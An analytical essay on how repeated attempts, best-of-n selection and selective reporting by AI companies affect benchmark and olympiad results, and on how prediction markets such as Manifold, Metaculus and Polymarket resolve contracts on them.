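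The matching estimate for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k runs in which every run is correct. In the same example, 3 of the 45 possible pairs contain two correct runs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 7%. The estimate of pass^4 is zero because only three runs are correct.

Both formulas need at least k runs, and many more for a steady estimate. Chen and colleagues used 200 runs per problem for values of k up to 100. Published results often use far fewer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the many papers that report only pass@1, often from a single run, and seldom give the number of runs. One run on a six-problem exam is weak evidence about the system. The system in the example above would win gold on its first run a third of the time, and anyone who saw only that run might think it wins gold reliably.

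Developers can also tune a model for one measure in ways that lower its score on another. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choices are. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. A higher temperature makes each try less reliable but the set of tries more varied, which can raise pass@k because only one of the k tries has to be correct. If a contract permits many tries, the developer has a reason to enter its model at a higher temperature.

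### When the runs are not independent

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, so that a failure on the first run doesn't change the chance of success on the second. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists this as one of the formula's two critical assumptions, the other being a reasonably large number of runs. Fresh runs of the same model on the same prompt are independent. The assumption fails if a later run has access to an earlier one's results, or if somebody rewrites the prompt between runs.

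If the four exams in the example were independent, at least one would win gold 80% of the time, and all four would win gold 1% of the time. If they were copies of one another, both figures would be 33%. Runs that tend to repeat the same mistakes fall somewhere in between, so the formulas overstate the value of extra attempts and understate the chance that every run wins gold.

Runs can also complement each other. Suppose only one of four methods solves a problem, and the system picks a method at random each time. A single run succeeds 25% of the time, and at least one of four independent runs succeeds 68% of the time. If a scaffold assigns a different method to each run, one of the four always succeeds.

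Another mistake is to apply an average across problems to each problem. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an average pass rate doesn't show how the chance of success varies from task to task. The system in the example solves four of the six problems on average, or 67%. If it had a 67% chance on every problem, four tries per problem and a perfect selector would give it the full score of 42 about 93% of the time. Its actual chance of a 42 is zero, because it never solves the sixth problem.

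Yao and colleagues' results include a real example. In their simulated shop, the model GPT-4o handled about 61% of customer requests correctly on a single try. If every request had been equally hard, it would have got all eight tries right only 0.61⁸, or 2%, of the time. The measured figure was about 25%. Some requests were evidently easy enough for the model to get right nearly every time, while it often failed on others. Applying the pass^k formula to the average would have understated the model's consistency by a factor of more than ten.

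### Who picks the answer

Generating a hundred candidate programs helps a developer only if there is a way to pick out a good one. Chen and colleagues measured this with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, on 164 programming problems. With one sample per problem, it solved 37.7%. With 100 samples per problem, submitting the one with the highest average probability raised the figure to 44.5%, and using the benchmark's own tests to choose raised it to 77.5%. Selecting by average probability therefore captured only about a sixth of the gain from perfect selection.

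In a competition, any of four selectors may do this job:

- The system itself can compare its candidates and submit the one it judges best.
- A proof checker such as Lean can reject every candidate with a faulty step.
- The contest's judge can grade one submission after another, as in programming contests, where contestants learn within the exam whether a program worked.
- A person can look at the marks for several complete attempts and announce the best.

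If the system or a proof checker chooses which solution to submit, the markers see one solution per problem, as they do from a student. The rejected candidates use computing power, which a contract can limit separately, but they give the system no information about what the markers would accept. In a programming contest, the judge grades every submission, but an AI that stays within the allowance for human contestants gets no more graded attempts than they do.

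A company that picks the best of four marked exams has had three more graded attempts than any student. In the example, that raises the chance of gold from 33% to 80%, and readers can't detect it if the company withholds the other three exams. If someone at the company picks a solution before it is marked, that is human help, which many contracts forbid, but it isn't an extra graded attempt.

In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl, like Tao, compared best-of-n selection to students submitting only the best of their solutions. This is a fair objection to comparing an AI with one student. But the students would have to recognise the best solution without a marker's help, and the Codex figures suggest that this can be harder than producing it.

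Traders on Manifold's "IMO 2025" market disagreed about how many tries an AI should get. One pointed out that contestants have a single chance at each question and hoped the market would not judge the AI on pass@k. Another answered that a model could have a billion tries at a formal proof, because solving the problem matters and efficiency doesn't. He said written proofs would be judged on pass@1, since nobody was going to read and grade ten samples.

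He was right about formal proofs, as long as the attempts fit into the exam's time limit. Lean rejects the failed attempts, so the system still submits one proof per problem. For written proofs, he was right that the markers would probably read only one solution, but a model can write dozens and choose among them before the markers see any. Calling such a result pass@1 is consistent with treating a run as one pass of the whole system, but it could mislead readers into thinking the model wrote only one proof.

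The market's written rules set no limit on the number of attempts, so they didn't settle the first trader's worry. A lab could have had several complete exams marked and reported the best without breaking any rule.

### Thirty-two candidates for one proof

MathArena's test on the 2025 IMO problems shows how much a model can gain by choosing among its own proofs. For each problem, each model wrote 32 proofs and judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament. Human judges graded only the winner. GPT-5 had the best average, 16 points, over four runs of this procedure per problem.

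One of the judges looked briefly at some of the raw proofs, found many of them very weak, and estimated that without selection the models would probably have scored below 10%, or about 4 points out of 42. This was only a quick impression, but the difference selection seems to have made is too large to ignore. The judge also noticed that some rejected proofs read more coherently than the selected ones but contained more factual errors, so the models weren't just choosing the best-written text.

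GPT-5's 24 graded answers were selected from 768 proofs, 32 for each answer. Even with this selection, its score of 16 points was below the 19 needed for bronze. A contract that allowed only one unselected proof per problem would also have resolved no, by a much wider margin, and its price would have reflected the model's chances without selection.

Seed Prover, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance, wrote its proofs in Lean, so the proof checker selected the correct attempts. It solved four of the 2025 IMO problems, which Scientific American describes as a silver-level performance that took days, and reached gold level after more attempts. A contract on the result therefore has to say when the attempts end. The system would eventually satisfy "solves five problems of the 2025 IMO" but not "solves five within the contestants' hours", because even its first four solutions took longer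 than that.

### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

Programming contests allow repeated attempts. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), students write programs to solve six problems over two days. Each problem is worth 100 points, and a program earns some of them for each group of tests it passes. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem (*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). Roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold.

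OpenAI tried the 2024 problems with and without the limit. The results appear in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

| System | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50, picked at random from its candidates | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50, picked by a selection procedure | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | 395.64 |

OpenAI built o1-ioi for this contest and entered it live, where it scored 213 points and placed in the 49th percentile. Selecting its submissions carefully added 57 points over choosing them at random. Lifting the submission limit added another 149, which raised the same system's score to 362, just above the gold cut-off of about 360.

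With 10,000 submissions per problem, the contest's tests do most of the selecting, so the system only has to generate a good program, without identifying it. Codex-S similarly relied on the benchmark's tests to select the best of its programs. This is the only case in which a judge's feedback amounts to extra graded attempts, 9,950 per problem.

A contract that asked only for a gold-level score on the IOI problems could have resolved yes on the 362 points. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, which covered results before 2025, also required "the same time limits and submission judging rules" as for contestants. One trader linked to a report of an AI result and asked whether gold by that method would count, assuming it wouldn't. Another pointed to the limit of 50 submissions. The market resolved no.

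OpenAI's later model o3 removed the difficulty by scoring 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem and without the hand-built strategies that o1-ioi had relied on. This result mattered for the Metaculus question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (qumeric, 2022), which asked when an AI would do well enough on an IOI test to earn gold. Its criteria allowed up to 50 submissions with limited feedback and five hours for each set of three problems. They ruled out internet access and required the test to come from the most recent IOI, but they did not require an official entry.

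Metaculus resolved the question with the date February 3, 2025, almost ten months before the forecasters' estimate of November 28. The o3 paper is very probably the reason. It came out that month, when the 2024 contest was still the latest, and reported a result within the submission limit. A trader then posted a link to the paper on the second edition of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, which covered results before 2026, and noted that the Metaculus question had resolved. Manifold's market resolved yes on April 18. The paper also reported the 10,000-submission result, which could not have met the criteria.

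February 3 fits the paper's publication, but OpenAI may have run the test earlier. A commenter on the earlier Manifold market had explained that the day of the evaluation counted, not the day a model came out. If OpenAI ran the test in December 2024, the market for results before 2025 would have had grounds to resolve yes that nobody could see when it closed.

By the 2025 IOI, OpenAI no longer needed to relax the rules. Its system ranked sixth against 330 human contestants under the five-hour limit and the cap of 50 submissions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. Under the cap, a system can still write many more programs than it submits. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, got a gold-level score on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download.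 Their software generates many programs, groups those that behave alike, ranks the groups and takes turns submitting from them. If a hundred programs make the same mistake and are grouped together, the system wastes only one submission on it.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports how the score grows with the number of candidates. The model wrote 40 candidate programs per round, using the judge's verdicts from earlier rounds. The rounds are therefore not independent, which is useful because the model can learn from each verdict what to avoid. The model reached 439.28 points, enough for gold, within 2,000 generations, and 507.66 within 5,000.

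The paper describes this as working under the IOI's official rules. But the contest allows 50 submissions for each *problem*, while the paper allots up to 50 rounds to each *subtask*, and a problem has several subtasks. If every round ended in a submission, the total for one problem could exceed the limit. A resolver would want to know how many submissions were made for each problem before accepting the score.

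### Nine tries at the last problem

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, sets no such cap, but each wrong submission on a problem that a team later solves adds 20 minutes to the team's penalty time. Penalty time breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems.

At the 2025 finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the system got 11 right on the first submission and needed nine submissions for the hardest (quoted in Willison, 2025). The eight wrong submissions would have added 160 minutes to a team's penalty time. They didn't affect first place because the best human team solved 11 problems, but they could have decided the contest against another team with 12. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, an official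 judge evaluated the submissions alongside the students', so all nine tries were part of the official attempt, not something the company did beforehand.

A system whose first submission is correct may have made several attempts before submitting. GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. They could run their code before submitting it. Google's Gemini, which solved 10 problems, worked in a similar way. According to Google DeepMind (2025), several agents proposed solutions, ran tests and improved their programs using all the agents' attempts. Human teams also test their code before submitting it, so testing is less of an advantage here than it would be at the IMO, where students can't test a proof.

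*Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports 10 of the 12 problems solved, eight of them within 100 submissions. That is a much weaker result than solving 11 problems on the first submission, but a contract that counted only solved problems would score the two systems similarly. A problem solved on the hundredth submission would carry a penalty of 20 minutes for each of the 99 earlier submissions, or 33 hours in a five-hour contest. An ICPC market meant to track what a team could achieve should therefore resolve on final rank, including penalties.

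### Being right every time

Contracts on AI competition results nearly always depend on whether a system succeeded once. A system can succeed once and still fail often, even on easy questions, so a user who depends on it needs to know its failure rate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

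The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four chances, they got at least one answer right in every question family. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

For the best models, simple arithmetic explains much of the drop. If each of four independent tries succeeds 97% of the time, all four will succeed about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), so the strict score doesn't necessarily mean that the models have a special weakness with rewording. For all five models, a contract on "at least 95% accuracy" would resolve yes if it counted a single try and no if it required consistency across tries.

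Some scoring rules appear to reward consistency but do not. An organiser might run every entry twice and give one point for two correct answers and half a point for one. If a system has probability p of solving a problem on each run, its expected score is p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p), which simplifies to p. An erratic system therefore scores the same on average as it would on a single run. To penalise inconsistency, the organiser would have to give less than half a point for one correct answer out of two.

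A contract could also require gold on each of four IMO runs, but that is a hard test to pass. A system that solved each of five problems 95% of the time would win gold on a single run 77% of the time, but on all four only 36% of the time. Even if it solved each problem 99% of the time, it would fail the four-run test nearly one time in five.

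## What selective reporting does to a result

A test that requires gold on four runs works only if someone outside the company sees all four. Most announcements describe a single success, and the company decides whether to mention earlier attempts. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, finds "severe reporting bias" in much of the public evidence on what AI can do in mathematics. People announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made.

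Selective reporting can happen without anybody lying. Suppose a company has three unreleased models and tries each one on the new IMO paper the night the problems come out. All three fall short of gold. An engineer changes a setting and runs the third model again, and it solves five problems. The company sends the five proofs to former medallists, who mark them fairly, and then publishes the proofs with an accurate account of that run. Nobody writes up the other runs, because the people involved thought of them as debugging. Traders see one system and one score of 35, and a contract on whether an AI reaches gold resolves yes.

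### What an announcement is worth

Suppose traders believe that a company's system is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of gold on each attempt, or weak, with a 10% chance. The company says in advance that it will make one attempt, and it wins gold. The chance that the system is strong then rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

Now suppose the company could have made up to ten attempts in private, stopping at the first success. A strong system would almost certainly succeed at least once, but a weak one would also have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of doing so. Given the same announcement, the chance that the system is strong is now only 1/(1 + 0.65), or 61%.

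| Attempts the company could make in private | Strong system produces an announcement | Weak system produces an announcement | Chance that an announced system is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 2 | 96% | 19% | 83% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 34% | 74% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 65% | 61% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 99.5% | 50% |

With 50 possible attempts, the announcement tells traders nothing about the system, because they would have heard it either way.

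Before the exam, a contract on whether this company announces a gold is worth 45 cents if it gets one attempt and 83 cents if it gets ten, even though the system and the exam are the same. After the announcement, a second contract might pay out if the same system wins gold on a fresh paper in one supervised attempt. That contract is worth 72 cents if the first gold came from a single pre-announced attempt, but 52 cents if there could have been ten attempts.

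The company could repair most of this damage by saying how many attempts it made. If traders believe its statement that the gold came on the first attempt, their estimate returns to 89%. The figure is 64% if the gold came on the second attempt and 28% if it came on the third, because a strong system rarely fails twice in a row. A company that succeeded on its first attempt therefore has a good reason to say so, and traders should be a little suspicious of one that doesn't. But a company that succeeded on its ninth attempt can also claim it was the first, and nobody can check that claim for a private model.

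Failures are also informative if traders hear about them. If a company announces a single attempt in advance and then does not report a gold medal, the chance that its system is strong falls to 18%. Without the announcement, silence could also mean that the company never tried.

### The best of several scores

Reporting only the best of several attempts also inflates a system's score. If its results follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four about 1.0, the best of ten about 1.5, and the best of 50 about 2.2. The first few extra attempts add the most, so a company doesn't need hundreds of runs to make its system look better.

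If a system averaged 26 points on an IMO paper with a standard deviation of 4, a typical run would have won silver in 2026. Its best score in ten runs would average about 32, above that year's gold cut-off of 29. If the company then ran the system once more, the expected score would still be 26.

If the ten attempts came instead from ten different systems, the winner may really be better than the others. The share of its lead that remains on a fresh test depends on the spread in true ability between the systems, T, and the spread due to luck, L. When ability and luck both follow bell curves, that share is, on average, T²/(T² + L²). If the systems are identical, T is zero and the whole lead is luck. If ability and luck vary equally, the winner keeps half its lead on average.

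### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method then turns millions of these votes into a score for each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies could test several private versions of a model on the site at once and publish a score only for the version they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The researchers saw no private tests by academic labs. Several of the researchers disclose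 that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

To measure the effect of luck alone, researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models from other companies or labs in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped. The margins were about 20 points either way, and if they are 95% intervals, identical copies would score at least 17 points apart nearly a quarter of the time. But the overlap doesn't answer the complaint, because a gap that reflects no difference in ability can still move a model past four rivals if its maker publishes only the higher score.

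Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave two figures that are hard to reconcile, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and one of about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena objected that these gains depend on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. By the bell-curve figures, the three gains imply standard deviations of about 65, 27 and 5 points. So the two sides mostly agree about how selection works but disagree about how much scores vary between versions.

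LMArena's operators and the researchers also measure different things. The operators count only the part of the gain that comes from luck, and they consider it a good use of the site when a company picks a version that users really do prefer. The researchers object to the gain from that choice too, because only some companies were testing many versions. LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any company may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for.

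Luck affects a Chatbot Arena score less as the published model collects more votes. LMArena also planned to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. An Olympiad's problems are new only once, so a lucky score of 35 stays on the record. The closest equivalent to fresh votes is the next year's exam, and a market can settle long before then. Even a contract on which model leads Chatbot Arena on a given day could resolve on a lucky score that would have fallen a month later.

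### One company or a hundred

In a comment on Manifold, Christiano wrote that the rules for his bet with Yudkowsky barred a company from making a hundred attempts and reporting the best, or from defining a hundred AI systems and reporting whichever one got gold. But a company could divide its computing power between a hundred approaches, each using 1% of the total, and use any automatic rule to decide which looked most promising. If a hundred companies each had their own computing power, all of them could try, and one success would be enough.

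The distinction between splitting one budget across several approaches and making a hundred full attempts is easy to defend. Splitting the budget weakens each approach and still gives the company only one graded result, while the only drawback of making a hundred full attempts is the extra electricity used.

The distinction between a hundred attempts by one company and one attempt by each of a hundred companies is harder to justify. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of gold, the chance of at least one gold in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, no matter who makes them. A trader who wants to know how good the winning system is faces the same problem in both cases, because somebody picked the winner after the results came in.

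There are still good reasons for the rule. A company can cheaply and secretly make more attempts, but it can't create ninety-nine competitors. The number of labs with a serious chance also reflects the state of AI, and is arguably part of what the two men were forecasting. If the question is whether *any* AI succeeds, the probability should be higher with a hundred capable labs than with one.

The price of such a contract depends partly on how many companies traders expect to enter. If each entrant has an independent 10% chance of success, yes is worth 19 cents with two entrants and 65 cents with ten, even though no system has improved. At the 2026 IMO, the organisers graded AI solutions, but the companies announced their own scores. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) notes that Huawei and Xiaohongshu were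 the first labs to announce, and that others might follow. A lab that does badly has no reason to announce its score. Official grading helps ensure that the announced scores are accurate, but it shows how many entrants failed only if the organisers publish a full list.

Christiano wrote his rule for a world in which only companies with large computer clusters could attempt the IMO. The rule is harder to apply to public models, because anyone with an account can enter. If a thousand people each run the same model once and one of them gets gold, the rule's wording is unclear, because the attempts are separate but all use one company's system and, in most cases, its computers. Two teams at the same company, each with its own cluster, would raise a similar question. A contract could avoid both problems by counting attempts per model instead of per company.

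### Why a proof may be enough

One can also argue that selective reporting doesn't matter for mathematics. If a system proves a theorem after 999 failures, the theorem is proved, and an AI has shown that it can prove it. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that "an accepted proof is a proof", referring to proofs that pass a Lean check.

For long proofs I would expect this argument to persuade most mathematicians, since nobody writes one by luck.

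Short answers can be guessed. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that could submit 100 different guesses would include the right one 10% of the time by chance.

The argument also needs a checker that doesn't make mistakes. Suppose a human or AI marker wrongly accepts 2% of flawed proofs. If a company submits 50 flawed proofs for marking and publishes any that pass, it has a 64% chance of publishing at least one. Selective reporting therefore makes lenient marking more harmful, because the company publishes the proofs the marker got wrong. Checking proofs with Lean's kernel avoids this problem as long as the formal statement is right.

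Even a perfect checker can show only that the system succeeded once. Adamczewski and Bloom, writing about the Erdős problems, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". These problems are a large collection of questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI companies have been using them to show what their systems can do. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at these problems, in which 1–2% succeeded. In August 2026, 652 of the problems on Bloom's website were open. At that success rate, a company that tried them all would have 7 to 13 solutions to announce, each a real achievement.

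Adamczewski and Bloom fixed a list of 68 open problems in advance so that they could report successes as a share of all attempts. Each system attempts each problem once, with no human guidance and a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and the researchers report every result. Of the five systems they tested, GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, or about two problems, and the others solved none. Bloom had picked the hardest and most interesting problems still open after AI had already solved several famous ones, so the low score is unsurprising and doesn't invalidate the earlier successes.

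Whether a market's resolution criteria should cover failed attempts depends on the question. "An AI proves this conjecture by December" can be resolved with only a checked proof, but "AI can solve problems like this one" also requires counting the failures.

### A best score, with a label

Cline's test of eight models on the 2026 IMO problems shows that disclosure helps but can be incomplete. Cline ran every model several times and took its best score on each problem, because faults in Cline's own software had interfered with the models' tool calls and it wanted models to lose points for their mathematics, not for these faults. Cline explains this in its write-up and warns that retries and small prompt changes can shift the scores.

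Selective reporting hardly matters for GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 42, since other groups got the same score. It matters a lot for the headline result, DeepSeek V4 Flash's 30 points, which is one point above the gold cut-off. The model solved three problems completely, for 21 points, and got the other nine from partial credit of 4, 3 and 2. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, scored each proof, and a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, settled their disagreements.

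If each of those three partial scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, and Cline took the best of three runs for each problem, selection would have added about 0.85 points per problem, or 2.5 in total. A typical run would then have scored 27 or 28, which is silver. Cline doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't make this correction properly.

The price has a similar problem, because the 12 cents covers only the best run, while the score may combine problems from several runs. If so, there may be no 12-cent run that scored 30. A contract on "gold for under $1" would need to specify whether the $1 limit includes the cost of failed runs.

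Christiano's rules gave no partial credit and did not let anyone report the best of many attempts, so DeepSeek's result would have failed on both counts. A contract that required only "a score at or above the gold cut-off, as reported by a third party" could have resolved yes.

### What developers report

Readers can't count on disclosure as good as Cline's. *GardenBench* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that AI companies often publish their own evaluations selectively, and that outside researchers have measured lower scores than the developers did on some benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on tests of dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology, and found that reporting practices varied considerably between companies.

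That comparison used a checklist from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which lists for developers to report the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, the result of each major variation of the test, and whether the published score is the highest they obtained. The last item is there because a company looks better with a low score in a test of dangerous knowledge, so it has a reason to leave out the most alarming result. Traders have the opposite concern, since a company looks better with a high score in a contest. The same disclosures would serve both purposes, because readers who have all the results can't be misled by which one the company chose to publish.

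*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a more general template for reporting how the choice of model and setup could have affected scores and rankings. Companies can ignore these recommendations.

Even in a detailed report, a small choice about which figure to use can change how a contract resolves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult computing tasks. Anthropic measured 44.4% at the effort setting where the model scored best and 43% at the highest setting, and describes the difference as noise. Harbor, which ran the test separately, got 43.3%. A contract with a threshold of 44% would resolve yes on the first figure and no on the other two. Anthropic published all three, so a resolver could see the choice.

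### Twenty-four solutions and a packet

The same document describes one of the more careful developer-run attempts at the IMO. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 write four independent solutions to each of the six 2026 problems without tools. Three AI models judged each solution against a marking scheme that another model had written and Anthropic had checked against published solutions. A solution counted as correct only if all three judged it correct, and all 24 passed.

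Human experts then graded one solution per problem. Anthropic had committed in advance to using the first in each packet, so nobody could choose the best of the four. The experts gave all six solutions full marks, for a total of 42.

A perfect score of 42 is much more informative if the company specifies in advance which solution counts. Suppose a weaker system has a 60% chance of getting each solution right. It would get a perfect score 86% of the time if the company could pick a correct solution from every packet that contained one, but only 5% of the time if the first solution in each packet counted.

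Publishing the results for all 24 also helps. A system with an 88% chance on each problem would get 24 out of 24 only about 5% of the time, so Opus 5's true average on this paper is probably at least that high. A system at exactly 88% would still score 42 on a single run less than half the time, but it would win gold about 84% of the time.

As an exception to the procedure, Anthropic replaced any attempt that used up its allowance of 256,000 tokens with a new one at a lower effort setting. This happened for one solution. A student who runs out of time doesn't get to start again, so a strict resolver might count the original attempt as a failure. If that attempt was the first in its packet, the total would fall from 42 to 35, which is still six points above the gold cut-off.

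Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it chose the first solution in advance and made no earlier attempts at the paper. The account also gives a limit in tokens, not hours, so it couldn't settle a contract that required the contestants' time limit. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic's own models, but the human marks make this less concerning.

### Registering an attempt

To deal with selective reporting, researchers in medicine and psychology preregister their studies by depositing a dated plan with a public registry before they collect any data. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require preregistration and argues that they should, though it acknowledges that researchers in other fields find it can cause stress and lengthen projects.

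*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because high costs used to discourage researchers from repeating an experiment until they got the result they wanted. At 12 cents an exam, a hundred attempts at the IMO would cost $12. A common objection is that if a run costs a dollar and takes half a minute, a researcher can secretly try everything first and register the version that worked. The paper proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, but that still relies on their honesty.

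*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a way to reduce p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a publishable result. Researchers register a test for models that haven't been released yet, so nobody can run it on those models in secret beforehand. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered their final protocol, with rules for which future models would be eligible. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, provided the result that counted, and they treated five later models as follow-ups.

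The IMO suits advance registration because its problems are secret until the exam. The week before, a company could register its system, scaffold, number of runs and rule for choosing answers. It couldn't have tried them on the problems, and if it then published nothing, a market could treat that as a failure. The AI track of the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) had a version of this in 2026. According to IOAI's *AI Model Track*, organisations had to complete full registration by July 27, about a week before the contest. The earlier expression of interest wasn't binding, so a contract should count entrants as of the July 27 deadline.

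Registration makes failures visible only if somebody publishes them. Under the track's rules (IOAI, 2026), the ranking marks entries whose process the Jury verified, but a private model's score appears only as a percentile. Singh and colleagues proposed stricter rules for Chatbot Arena, under which the site would permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company could test at once, for example to three. The limit matters because a company could otherwise register a hundred systems and be open about it, and most headlines would still be about the winner.

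A company can still run its registered system ten times during the exam and submit the best run as if it were the only one. A short time limit doesn't help if the ten runs happen in parallel. This can be ruled out only if the organisers run the system themselves, as First Proof did in its second round, or if outsiders can repeat the result.

A repeat is very informative. In the example with ten possible private attempts, the announcement left a 61% chance that the system was strong. If outsiders then run the same system once on a fresh competition paper and it wins gold, the chance rises to 92%, higher than after a single pre-announced success. If it fails, the chance drops to 25%.

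## Who settles the market, and on what evidence

When outsiders repeat an attempt, their result can affect a market only if it reaches the resolver in time and the criteria allow it as evidence. The resolver may be the user who wrote the question, an employee of the platform, a crowd of anonymous token holders or a regulated exchange. These resolvers make different mistakes, and traders have different ways to contest their decisions.

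### Creators and platform staff

On Manifold, the question's creator reads the evidence that traders post in the comments and picks an outcome once the result is out. The creator usually knows better than anyone what the question meant, but can misread a technical paper or lose interest. A creator who has bet on the question also has a reason to favour one side. A trader who objects can argue in the comments and then go to the moderators, who correct bad faith and plain mistakes but leave defensible rulings alone, including those on debatable points such as whether a scaffold is part of a model.

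On Metaculus the administrators decide, and a forecaster who disagrees can only try to persuade them. Staff have less reason to care which side wins than a market creator who has bet on the outcome, but they handle many questions and may know little about a particular contest. According to *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (Shepstone, 2026), Polymarket's Markets Team determines outcomes on its US exchange, while its international exchange relies on holders of the UMA token. Different people can therefore resolve the same question depending on where the trader lives.

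### Two hours, then a vote

The international process has up to five steps:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone who disagrees can dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays out.
3. A first dispute cancels the proposal and starts a second round.
4. A second dispute opens a debate of 24 to 48 hours, in which people post evidence on UMA's Discord server.
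5. Token holders vote for about 48 hours. Votes stay hidden until the end and count in proportion to the tokens behind them, and voters on the losing side can forfeit some of theirs.

A disputed market takes four to six days in all, according to Polymarket. About 98.5% of markets never reach a vote.

Some Polymarket markets accept outcomes only from approved proposers, although Polymarket tells users that anyone can propose one. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a version of the UMA contract for Polymarket to manage, and since September 2025 Polymarket has chosen which markets to restrict. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires proposers to have made at least five proposals in the past six months, with an accuracy above 95%. Risk Labs, which develops UMA, keeps the list. Incorrect proposals fell by 59% in the first month, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). The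 first version of the list also included Polymarket and Risk Labs staff, and Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* notes that the addresses on it are anonymous.

The sums at stake discourage people from proposing an outcome in a doubtful case. According to Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*, a successful proposer usually earns $5 and a wrong one loses $750. Someone with no other stake in the market therefore has reason to propose an outcome only if they are more than 99.3% sure of it (750/755). Few people could be that sure whether a gold-level score counts as a "gold medal", so whoever proposes an outcome in such a market probably holds contracts in it.

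The bond also deters disputes. A trader who would lose $200 under a wrong proposal must risk $750 to contest it. Leaving aside any reward for winning the dispute, this is worthwhile only if she thinks her chance of success is at least 79%. If nobody disputes the proposal within two hours, the outcome is final. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* describes a baseball market that resolved wrongly, and notes that the system depends on someone being available to object. That is less certain for a thinly traded contract such as Polymarket's on the 2026 IMO.

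If the question reaches a vote, the penalty for losing gives voters a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose. That will be the true answer if the vote is about the score of a football match, but if the contract is ambiguous, voters will look for a hint about how others read it, and the obvious hint is a statement from Polymarket.

Large holders can also sway a vote. In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Nobody had confirmed a deal, but the vote came out yes after one holder used three accounts to cast five million tokens, about 25% of the vote. A bloc of that size needs only about a third of the remaining votes to win. Polymarket called the case unprecedented and paid no refunds.

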